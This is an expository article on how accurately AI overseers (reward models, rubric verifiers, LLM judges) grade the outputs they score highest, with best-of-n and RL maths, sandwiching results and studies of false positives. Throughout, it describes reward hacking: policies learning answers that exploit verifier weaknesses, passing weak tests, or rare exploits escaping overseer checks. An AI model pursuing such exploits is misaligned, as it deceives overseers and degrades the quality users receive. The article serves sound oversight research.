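# How accurate an overseer is on the outputs it scores highest, and why training depends on it

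## What an overseer's score does in training

An overseer is whatever grades an AI model's outputs during training. It can be a person, a person with an AI assistant, a model built to predict human preferences, or a general-purpose language model acting as judge. Training makes outputs with high grades more likely and outputs with low grades less likely, so over many updates the model drifts towards whatever the overseer rates highest. Anyone about to start training therefore has to decide whether the overseer is accurate enough to train against. The usual evidence is a single figure for how often the overseer agrees with better graders, but that figure can be high even if the overseer misgrades the outputs that training will favour.

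### Sixteen answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a model which condition best explains a patient's symptoms. The model writes sixteen answers, an overseer scores them all, and the top one either goes to the user or is used to train the model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model in much this way on about 20,000 medical questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote sixteen answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, scored them. They trained Qwen with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes an answer more probable if it scored above the average of its sixteen and less probable if it scored below.

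The model that writes the answers is the *policy*. The *score* is the number the overseer gives an answer, and it is the learning algorithm's only information about the answer's quality. If one of the sixteen answers is wrong and dangerous but sounds confident, only a low score can keep training from reinforcing it.

In this case the overseer had two parts. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and the *verifier* is the model that decides which of them an answer meets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, describe a rubric for a diagnosis question: naming the right condition and recognising it as an emergency carry high weight, mentioning the typical treatment carries low weight. The score is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. With weights of 3, 3 and 1, an answer that gets the condition and the urgency but forgets the treatment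 scores 6/7, or about 0.86. (Gunjal and colleagues also tried letting the judge read the rubric and give one overall rating from 1 to 10. That version did best in their tests, although sixteen answers on a ten-point scale are bound to include ties.)

The verifier may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the rubric may omit something important. If the rubric omits something important, even a flawless verifier can give a bad answer full marks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports both failures in medical and science training runs.

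An older kind of overseer is the *reward model*, typically a language model with an extra output that returns a single number. Its developers train it on pairs of answers, each labeled with the answer a person preferred, until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. Preference pairs became the standard training data because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025).

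To identify an error by any of these overseers, we need a second, more trusted grade for the same output, called the *reference grade*. It stands in for true quality, and how well it does so varies considerably. For exam questions, it comes from an answer key. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of humans and trained other, mostly much smaller reward models on its preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models from different companies, which they carefully describe as a stronger reference and not the truth. Measured against human graders, the panel's members scored 79 to 81 on a 100-point accuracy measure (macro-F1, which counts "met" and "not met" verdicts equally), roughly as close as human graders come to one another. An overseer's "error" is therefore always a disagreement with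 a particular reference, and the reference will be wrong in a few of those cases.

### Keeping the best, or learning from it

There are two common ways to put a score to work. *Best-of-n* leaves the policy as it is. The policy draws $n$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for a prompt $x$, the overseer gives each a score $r(x, y_i)$, and the system keeps the one with the highest:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{i \le n} \; r(x, y_i)$$

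Sun and van der Schaar note that only the order of the scores matters here. An overseer that scores every answer two points too high selects the same answers as a perfectly calibrated one, so a large average error can be harmless.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Its usual objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

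The first term is the average score of the outputs that the policy $\pi$ writes for prompts from the training set $D$. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$, the policy before training. KL divergence measures this movement by averaging, over outputs that the new policy writes, the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. An output that has become ten times as probable contributes about 2.3 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near $\pi_0$, which limits the damage the overseer's mistakes can do, while a small $\beta$ lets training move the policy far from $\pi_0$ to find outputs that score well.

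Not every run includes the penalty. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their reinforcement learning experiments except those that tested the penalty itself, because in their setup it widened the gap between the score and the reference grade. Its effect on the reference grade was about the same as stopping the run early. Either way, the objective doesn't include true quality, so the score can keep rising while the reference grade falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

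### Sandwiching, and what its averages measure

It is hard to check how accurately a person with an AI assistant scores work, because the person needs the assistant to grade work they cannot grade alone. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an approach to this problem called *sandwiching*, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned it into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The experiment uses a model whose ability falls between that of two groups of people, non-experts and experts. The non-experts cannot reliably do or judge the task alone. The model has more of the relevant knowledge than they do but does not reliably apply it. The experts can grade the work, but they take part only at the end, when they check how well the non-experts did with the model's help. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice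 from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a textbook.

The first trial was a simplified version that used an answer key in place of the experts. Bowman and colleagues hired ten people, five for each of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and QuALITY, and let them chat with an assistant model while they worked through 100 questions. MMLU consists of exam questions from school to professional level. QuALITY consists of questions about stories of some 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept anyone from reading the story in full.

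| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoning attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

(The third row is itself a case of best-of-n: a reward model picked the reasoning attempt with the highest score.)

A person and model together did better than either alone, but the conditions were favorable. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which nobody supervising a model on unsolved problems would. The figures also exclude one participant per test who scored so high without help (84% and 89%) that they hardly counted as a non-expert. The more recent *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same basic measure, judging a method by the gap between what non-expert and expert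 supervision achieve.

Each accuracy in the table is an equally weighted average over all the questions. It measures how often such a team will answer correctly, but training against the team requires a different measure because selection does not treat items equally. If an overseer grades fifteen of the sixteen medical answers perfectly but gives the top score to a poor one, it is right on 94% of the items, yet best-of-16 selects the poor answer. If its one mistake is instead to mark a poor answer as even poorer, its accuracy is still 94%, but the mistake doesn't change which answer is selected.

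Bowman and colleagues report one result that comes closer to the question. When they pooled their participants' answers by confidence, the MMLU teams were right 78% of the time overall and only 81% of the time on answers where the pooled confidence was at its maximum. But 84 of the pooled answers were at that maximum, so the confidence scale barely distinguished between answers, and the result is weak evidence about accuracy on the top few percent. Participants sometimes accepted false claims from the model because the claims sounded plausible and they lacked the knowledge to check them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies how to help human judges with this problem when their assistant is usually but not always right, partly in the hope of getting better feedback for training.

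An overseer's average accuracy also depends on which outputs it covers. A test set stays fixed, but a policy in training keeps producing new outputs, including more of whatever the overseer has rewarded. Mahmoud and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, the same model that scored the sixteen answers above, as a verifier of medical rubrics. On answers from the untrained policy, it agreed with the majority of their panel on 82.9% of criteria. They then trained the policy against it and, at regular checkpoints, looked only at the criteria the verifier had newly begun to credit. All three panel members rejected 39% of those credits (by rubric weight) early in the run and 65% by the end. These percentages have a different denominator from the 82.9%, but the newly credited criteria show what the policy is learning. With a stronger verifier, which had 92.1% agreement, the share of rejected credits stayed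 between 15% and 21% throughout. Average agreement therefore ranked the two verifiers correctly, but it didn't show how much agreement is enough.

### Grading the choice

If the overseer's job is to choose, one can grade the choice. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, uses two measures for this. *Top-1 accuracy* is how often the output that the overseer ranks first is also the reference's best for that prompt, with ties broken at random. *Recovery* asks how much of the available improvement the overseer's choice brings:

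$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{overseer's pick} - \text{random pick}}{\text{best available} - \text{random pick}}$$

where each entry is an average reference grade over prompts. Perfect selection gives 100% and blind selection gives 0%.

Landesberg's example has four candidate answers to one prompt, with reference grades of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection would pick the answer graded 0.90. If an overseer gives all four the same score, the pick is random and has an average grade of about 0.74. That overseer's recovery is zero and its top-1 accuracy is 25%.

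With the same four numbers, these measures can differ widely from ordinary accuracy. Suppose an overseer ranks the 0.70 answer first, the 0.90 answer second and the other two correctly below them. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, but it selects the 0.70 answer every time, which is worse than choosing at random, and its recovery is about −27%. Another overseer ranks the 0.90 answer first and the other three in exactly the wrong order. It orders only three of the six pairs correctly, as many as expected by chance, yet its recovery is 100%.

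Top-1 accuracy and recovery can also give different results. If the runner-up had been worth 0.89, choosing it would have counted as a miss for top-1 accuracy but lowered the grade by only a hundredth of a point. Recovery is usually more informative for that reason, but it requires reference grades on a meaningful scale, while top-1 accuracy requires only knowing which answer is best.

### Which top

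This suggests a testable claim, that an overseer's errors on the outputs it scores highest affect the result of training more than the same errors elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues argue for a version of this, that the damage comes mainly from scoring errors in what they call the high-reward region.

"High-reward" can mean the outputs that the overseer ranks highest, the *top by score*, or the outputs that the reference ranks highest, the *top by quality*. An answer that exploits the overseer's weaknesses is in the top by score but far from the top by quality, while an excellent answer in an unfamiliar form may be in the top by quality but score low. Selection picks the top by score. A test on answers that experts have picked as outstanding would show whether the overseer recognises excellence, but it would contain none of the bad answers that the overseer mistakes for excellent ones. Zhang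 and colleagues describe the critical region by true quality, but the formula they derive weights outputs by score. In their examples where only part of the ranking is wrong, the errors only reorder answers within the best group or within the worst, so both tops have the same members, but with a real overseer the members can differ.

Best-of-n depends almost by definition on the overseer's accuracy on the outputs it scores highest, since a mistake that does not change which output ranks first has no effect. The case is less clear for reinforcement learning, because GRPO also pushes down answers that score below their group's average, so an undeserved low score on a good answer teaches the policy something wrong. Landesberg's measurements cannot settle how much these errors matter, since they cover selection with a fixed judge and involve no training runs. Landesberg offers the extension to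 training only as an analogy.

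## Working out which outputs the training will select

Anyone who has the starting policy and the overseer can estimate, before training begins, how often training will pick each output. The calculation is exact for best-of-n, but for reinforcement learning it describes an ideal that real runs only approximate, and it misses outputs too rare to appear in a sample from the starting policy.

### How best-of-n weights the ranking

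Take one prompt and rank everything the starting policy might write by the overseer's score. An output's percentile $u$ is the share of the policy's outputs that score below it, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If no two outputs tie, a random output's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, whatever the scores themselves look like. The best of $n$ draws lies below percentile $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the selected output's percentile:

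$$p_n(u) = n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) multiply the starting policy's probabilities by this expression. With sixteen draws, the top output becomes sixteen times as probable as it was, and an output in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less probable. With $n$ draws, the probability that the selected output comes from the top tenth of the ranking is $1 - 0.9^n$.

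| n | Selections from the top tenth | Selections from the top hundredth | Half of selections come from the top | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 16% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 4.2% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 1.1% | 3.17 |

At $n=16$, best-of-$n$ picks an output from the bottom half of the overseer's ranking once in 65,536 selections. Shuffling the scores within that half would make no noticeable difference to what best-of-16 returns.

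The last column follows from averaging the logarithm of the multiplier $n u^{n-1}$ over selected outputs. The average of $\log u$ over those outputs is $-1/n$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Researchers long used this formula as if it were exact for any model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-n can at most double the better output's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when the $n$ draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice. This holds if $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1, which at $n=16$ means that every output has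 a probability far below 0.4%. Long written answers usually meet this condition, but multiple-choice answers don't.

Ties in the score have a similar effect, and rubrics produce many of them. If a block of tied outputs stretches from percentile $a$ to percentile $b$, best-of-n selects from the block with probability $b^n - a^n$ and picks at random inside it. If the overseer gives full marks to 30% of outputs, best-of-16 returns an output with full marks 99.7% of the time, but each of these outputs becomes only about 3.3 times as probable, and raising $n$ further changes almost nothing. The quality of the selected output then depends on the average quality of all the outputs with full marks.

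The multiplier also limits how much an overseer's error rate can rise after selection. Since no output becomes more than $n$ times as probable, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) bounds the error on pairwise comparisons under best-of-n at $n$ times the error under the starting policy. An overseer that misorders 1% of ordinary pairs could misorder up to 16% of the pairs that include a best-of-16 selection. This worst case occurs when the errors are concentrated on the outputs that selection favors most, and an average error rate can't rule it out.

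### How reinforcement learning weights the scores

For a single prompt, the objective from the previous section is the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Moving the score inside the logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;=\; \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}), \qquad \pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

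where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of $\pi^{*}$ sum to one. Training cannot change the first term on the right. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$. The best possible policy is therefore the starting policy with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

Raising an output's score by $\beta$ multiplies its weight by about 2.7. On the medical rubric described earlier, an answer that omits the treatment scores 6/7. At $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the weight of an answer with full marks by 4.2 times as much as one with 6/7. If the verifier awarded the treatment criterion to the incomplete answer by mistake, training would favour that answer by the same factor.

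To compare this with best-of-n, suppose the scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that an output's score is also its percentile. With $\beta = 0.1$ the top tenth gets

$$\frac{e^{10} - e^{9}}{e^{10} - 1} \approx 63\%$$

of the weight, at a KL divergence of 1.30 nats. Best-of-9 takes 61% of its selections from the top tenth at 1.31 nats, and under both methods the average selected output sits at the 90th percentile. The match is close in general. Gui and colleagues proved that, for a given KL divergence, exponential weighting of the percentiles gives the highest possible win rate, meaning the chance of beating a random output from the starting policy. Best-of-n falls short of it by less than one percentage point at $n=2$, and by less still at larger $n$. The correspondence also has support in the limit: according to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), earlier work had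 shown that best-of-n and KL-constrained reinforcement learning become equivalent asymptotically.

Real scores are seldom evenly spread, and the methods then give different results, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores while exponential weighting uses the distances between them. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimum raises the average score by $\sigma/\beta$ standard deviations. With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of outputs gets 39% of the weight, and halving $\beta$ raises that to 76%. So the same $\beta$ favours high-scoring outputs more strongly on prompts where the overseer's scores vary more. For a real overseer, one can estimate the weights directly by sampling outputs for a prompt, computing $e^{r/\beta}$ for each, and dividing each result by the total. If one or two outputs have most of the weight,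 the sample is too small to show what training would favour.

An actual training run may stop well short of this optimum or take a different route. Without a KL penalty, the formula puts all the weight on the highest-scoring output, but in practice the number of updates determines how far the policy moves toward it. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in such runs, and that reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in score. A real run that reports 1.3 nats has therefore probably applied less selection than best-of-9. They advise against using KL to compare the two methods and found that the increase in the overseer's score was a better common scale.

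### Which errors near the top are expensive

Zhang and colleagues used the exponential weights to work out how different scoring errors affect the trained policy. Earlier theory mostly related the damage to overall measures of how far the score departs from true quality, and they wanted to know whether the location of the errors mattered. Their Theorem 1 rests on four assumptions:

- Training reaches the optimum $\pi^{*}$ exactly.
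- For each prompt, the true quality of the starting policy's outputs spreads evenly between 0 and 1, so quality is itself a percentile.
- The score is a function $f$ of true quality and of nothing else.
- The scores also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the overseer can put outputs in the wrong order but cannot, for example, give everything a high score.

Under these assumptions the KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, whatever mistakes the overseer makes. The expected quality of the trained policy is

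$$Q = \int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\, dt}$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of the output that the overseer places at percentile $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight that training gives to that percentile. The weight grows exponentially towards the top of the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues then plotted the result for four kinds of overseer. One ranks every output correctly, and another ranks them all in reverse. The "top c% wrong" overseer reverses the order only within the best c% of outputs, and the "worst c% wrong" overseer reverses it only within the worst c%. They concluded from the curves that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that an overseer that can rank the high-quality outputs accurately is good enough to guide reinforcement learning. Ranking only the best 10% correctly brought the win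 rate close to the optimum at moderate KL, and ranking the best 40% correctly kept it near the optimum throughout.

Putting numbers into their formula shows how much harm each pattern does. The last two rows add an error they did not plot, in which the overseer swaps some of the best outputs with an equal share of the worst.

| What the overseer gets wrong | β = 0.1 (KL 1.30) | β = 0.05 (KL 2.00) | β = 0.02 (KL 2.91) |
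|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.980 |
| Everything reversed | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Best tenth reversed | 0.890 | 0.923 | 0.919 |
| Best half reversed | 0.595 | 0.550 | 0.520 |
| Worst half reversed | 0.898 | 0.950 | 0.980 |
| Worst nine tenths reversed | 0.642 | 0.842 | 0.974 |
| Best and worst hundredth exchanged | 0.806 | 0.771 | 0.590 |
| Best and worst tenth exchanged | 0.331 | 0.172 | 0.086 |

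The rows for the best and worst half support the first conclusion, since reversing the best half greatly lowers quality and reversing the worst half has almost no effect. But reversing the best tenth also has little effect. It lowers quality by only 0.010 at $\beta=0.1$, and even with unlimited optimization quality would end no lower than 0.9, because the output the overseer scores highest is then the one at the 90th percentile. An overseer that cannot order the best tenth still selects very good outputs, provided it ranks all of that tenth above everything else.

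The second conclusion depends on this condition. In the "worst c% wrong" pattern, the overseer may rank the worst outputs above mediocre ones, but never above any of the best. If the worst nine tenths are reversed, the worst output rises only to the 90th percentile. But an overseer could order the best tenth perfectly relative to one another and still rank a few terrible outputs above all of them. The last two rows show errors of this sort. Exchanging the best and worst hundredth leaves 98% of the scores correct, yet at $\beta=0.1$ it causes a loss of 0.094, about nine times the loss from reversing the whole best tenth.

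So the overseer needs to keep poor outputs out of the top and to order the good ones. Ranking the top correctly is sufficient only if it includes both. In the theorem's terms, keeping poor outputs out matters far more. Picking at random from the truly best tenth gives an average quality of 0.95, so perfect ordering within that tenth could add at most 0.05.

Measuring quality in percentiles sometimes understates the value of ordering the top answers correctly, though. If only one answer in a hundred solves the problem, nearly all the value lies in picking that one out of the top tenth. Ordering also matters more as training goes on. Once the policy mostly writes answers that would earlier have ranked in the top tenth, most of what it can still learn comes from the differences among them.

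The theorem's third assumption is the least realistic. If the score depends on quality alone, two equally bad answers must get the same score, whereas a real overseer may reject a hesitant wrong answer and accept a confident one. The calculation survives without the assumption if one replaces $f^{-1}(u)$ with $m(u)$, the average reference grade of all outputs at score percentile $u$. For best-of-n the expected quality becomes

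$$Q_n = \int_0^1 m(u)\; n\,u^{\,n-1}\, du$$

If $m(u)$ rises all the way to $u=1$, more selection always helps. If it falls over the last percent or two because some of the answers the overseer scores highest are bad, a small $n$ will improve quality and a large $n$ will reduce it. Measurements from the bottom half of the overseer's scores cannot distinguish these cases.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones

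Many overseers only pass or fail an answer, as unit tests do for code. They can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative), and ordinary accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

Suppose 10% of a policy's answers to a problem are correct. Overseer A accepts every correct answer and also 10% of the wrong ones. Overseer B accepts only 10% of the correct answers but never a wrong one. Both give the right verdict on 91% of answers. If best-of-n picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all of them when it has accepted none, it returns a correct answer this often:

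| n | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 30% | 13% |
| 16 | 51% | 23% |
| 64 | 53% | 52% |
| 500 | 53% | 99% |

As the number of draws grows, the accuracy of the answer overseer A selects soon levels off at 100 in 190, because out of every 1,000 answers A accepts 100 correct and 90 wrong ones and cannot tell them apart. Overseer B accepts one answer in a hundred, so with sixteen draws it usually accepts none. With enough draws it nearly always accepts at least one, and every answer it accepts is correct. B overtakes A at $n=65$ draws.

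Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, proved this for pass/fail overseers in general. If a share $p$ of answers is correct and the overseer accepts every correct answer and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, then as $n$ grows the chance of selecting a correct answer approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

If the overseer has no false positives and accepts at least some correct answers, the chance of selecting a correct answer approaches 100%, and false negatives only slow the approach. False positives lower that limit, especially on hard problems. For an overseer that accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, the limit is 53% when one answer in ten is correct, but only 9% when one in a hundred is. To reach 90% on the harder problem, it could accept only about one wrong answer in 900.

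Each half of the theorem covers only one kind of mistake. When an overseer makes both kinds, false negatives lower the limit too, because they remove correct answers from the accepted pool and leave the wrong ones in it. If overseer A also rejected half of the correct answers, its limit would drop from 53% to 36%. For a given problem, the ratio of the overseer's acceptance rate for correct answers to its acceptance rate for wrong ones determines the limit.

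Agrawal and colleagues collected figures for process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. On a benchmark called PRMBench, Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 31% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B accepted 52% of correct steps and rejected 74% of wrong ones. The benchmark's summary score favours Qwen-PRM, 65.5 to 50.5. But GenPRM accepted correct steps 2.0 times as readily as wrong ones, against 1.4 times for Qwen-PRM, so picking at random among accepted steps would eventually do better with GenPRM. (A system that compares the numerical scores instead of the verdicts could do better with either model, and these figures can't tell us how much.)

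In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this limit in code. They had models attempt short programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark at least 200 times each. The benchmark's unit tests served as the overseer, and a more thorough set of hidden tests gave the reference grade. Weaker models wrote a larger share of programs that passed the unit tests but failed the hidden ones, so some of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers also subtracted points for each wrong program returned, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero.

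Their results also show that a false positive rate depends on the model being checked as well as the overseer. The unit tests were the same for every model, but weaker models were more likely to produce the kind of wrong program that passed. A few tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect, which an average over tasks would have hidden. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that automatic checks credited more solutions than manual grading did. Accuracy generally rose with more samples under both measures, but the gap between them did not close.

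The exponential formula gives the same limits for reinforcement learning. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy trained against overseer A is correct 53% of the time, and the one trained against B more than 99%. But the ideal policy for B is hard to reach. If training uses GRPO with groups of sixteen, about 85% of groups at the start contain no accepted answer, so all sixteen scores are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. In the remaining groups, training also makes the correct answers that B rejected less likely. False negatives can therefore greatly hinder training even when they barely change the theoretical optimum.

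### Outputs the starting policy rarely writes

Best-of-n can return only one of the n outputs it samples from the starting policy, so best-of-16 selects an output with a probability of one in 10,000 at most 0.16% of the time, however high its score. Exponential weighting does not have this limit. If the same output scores 0.5 above everything else and $\beta$ is 0.05, its probability grows about 22,000-fold relative to the rest, and it makes up 69% of what the ideal trained policy writes.

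Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that training can produce behaviour that sampling, in practice, would not reveal. A language model gives every permitted sequence of words some tiny probability, so few outputs are strictly impossible. But a behaviour can be so improbable that it would not appear in any realistic number of samples, and changing the model's weights can make it routine.

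Wahi illustrates the effect of selection with a made-up policy that has five possible outputs and an average true quality of 0.31. One overseer overrates the two rarest outputs, which are both poor and have probabilities of 3.5% and 0.5%. Best-of-8 raises quality to 0.68, but best-of-64 lowers it to 0.35, and it approaches 0.10 with more draws. The ideal reinforcement learning policy also improves and then gets worse as the penalty shrinks. A second overseer overrates the worst output, which is also the most common, and quality falls to 0.05 with only four draws. Selection therefore exposes errors on common outputs early but may not expose errors on rare ones until it becomes strong.

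Whether a real training run discovers a rare output depends partly on luck and budget. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. When only the full quotation earned the reward, a model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after a plateau of about 40 steps, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. They report that when the reward gives partial credit for getting closer, training can teach a behaviour that is nearly absent at the start. Rubrics also give partial credit, so they can lead a policy step by step towards good answers it would never have written at first, and they could lead it towards an exploit in the same way.

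Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found a way to predict when a model will learn a rare action. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. They then trained the models with a version of GRPO that rewarded only finished puzzles. The number of groups expected to contain at least one attempt that switched and won predicted whether a run would learn to switch. They could calculate this number from the starting model before training. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch; with 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did. When the pretraining games showed the switch in one of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. At one in 232, fifteen of twenty runs learned it when given four or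 eight times the training budget.

The runs that succeeded usually learned more than the specific action. Of 210 runs, 138 learned none of the nine rules, 53 learned all nine, and 19 learned some. In one run the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, a habit rewarded on some prompts can spread to prompts on which the overseer has never graded it. This doesn't happen in best-of-n, which treats each prompt separately. The habit in these experiments was useful, but the algorithm uses only the score, so a habit that merely exploits the overseer should spread in the same way.

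Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its starting abilities. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites some work claiming real improvement and other work finding that training mostly concentrates the model on answers it could already produce. It also proves that, when the reward covers only the final outcome, a significant improvement may in the worst case require exponentially many reward queries. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the effect depends on the order of training. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model improved both the accuracy of single answers and the chance that at least one of 32 answers was correct, but after supervised fine-tuning it mainly made the model more likely to give answers it already favored.

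A test of the overseer can miss even moderately rare outputs. If the starting policy produces an exploit once in 1,000 outputs, and the exploit scores above the ordinary answers to the same prompt, a test on 200 sampled outputs would miss it 82% of the time. The standard training run in the puzzle experiments used 102,400 attempts. In groups of sixteen, about 100 groups would contain the exploit even if training did not make it more common, and in those experiments 80 successful groups were enough for nine runs in ten. That threshold comes from models of at most 85 million parameters and may be quite different for large ones, but a training run will draw far more outputs than any test set holds.

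## Why good overall agreement can go with poor selection

An overseer's overall agreement is usually measured by the correlation $r$ between its scores and the reference grades. Under one set of assumptions, $r$ exactly predicts the gain from selection. But those assumptions often fail, and then an overseer with a fairly high $r$ may select outputs that are little better than random ones, or worse.

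### When correlation is enough

Take all the answers a policy might write to one prompt, and suppose that their scores and their true quality are jointly normal. Both follow bell curves, and a plot of one against the other is an oval cloud. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. An answer with score $s$ then has an average quality of $rs$, however high $s$ is. If $e_n$ is the expected highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, best-of-n picks an answer with an average score of $e_n$ and therefore an average quality of $r e_n$. Perfect selection would reach $e_n$, so

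$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{r\,e_n}{e_n} = r$$

for every $n$. Landesberg uses this result as a benchmark for real judges. With $r = 0.5$, best-of-16 gains 0.88 standard deviations of quality over a random pick, best-of-100 gains 1.25 and best-of-1,000 gains 1.62. An overseer this noisy makes plenty of mistakes, but more selection never hurts.

Even in this case, the correlation shrinks among the highest scores. If $r$ is 0.5 overall, it is only about 0.18 within the top 1% by score, because the scores there hardly differ while quality still varies almost as much as it does overall. Yet those outputs are on average 1.33 standard deviations better than a random one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that if the overseer's errors are normal and independent of quality, the correlation falls to zero as selection narrows, though extremely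 slowly. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption but kept the normal distributions. They found that quality still rises without limit as selection narrows, provided it varies more than the error does, and they call this the benign case. So a low correlation among the top-scored outputs doesn't show that an overseer is bad, and one has to look at how good those outputs are.

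### Agreement about prompts and agreement about answers

The benchmark computes $r$ over answers to the same prompt, but most reports pool answers to many prompts. Nearly every answer to an easy prompt is good. An overseer that could judge only how easy a prompt is, and gave every answer to it the same score, would therefore get a decent pooled correlation but choose among those answers at random.

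That kind of agreement doesn't help in training either. Adding the same number of points to every answer for a prompt doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks or how answers compare within a GRPO group, and the added points cancel out of the formula for the ideal policy.

Landesberg measured how much of an ordinary correlation comes from this source. For each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, GPT-5 scored four answers from 0 to 100. Three of the answers came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them under a different system prompt, and the fourth from the larger Llama-405B. The reference grades were labels already stored with the data. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with these grades overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Best-of-4 selection recovered 21.0% of the possible gain (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). Top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, compared with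 about 25% for random picks.

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference grades. The overall correlation splits accordingly:

$$r = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

With the reported values of $r$ and $r_{\text{within}}$, the second term is 0.06, which leaves 0.41 for the first. About seven eighths of the overall correlation therefore reflects agreement about which prompts got good answers. If nothing else had changed, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.19 had GPT-5's scores been perfectly *negatively* correlated with quality within every prompt, and only 0.63 had they been perfectly positively correlated.

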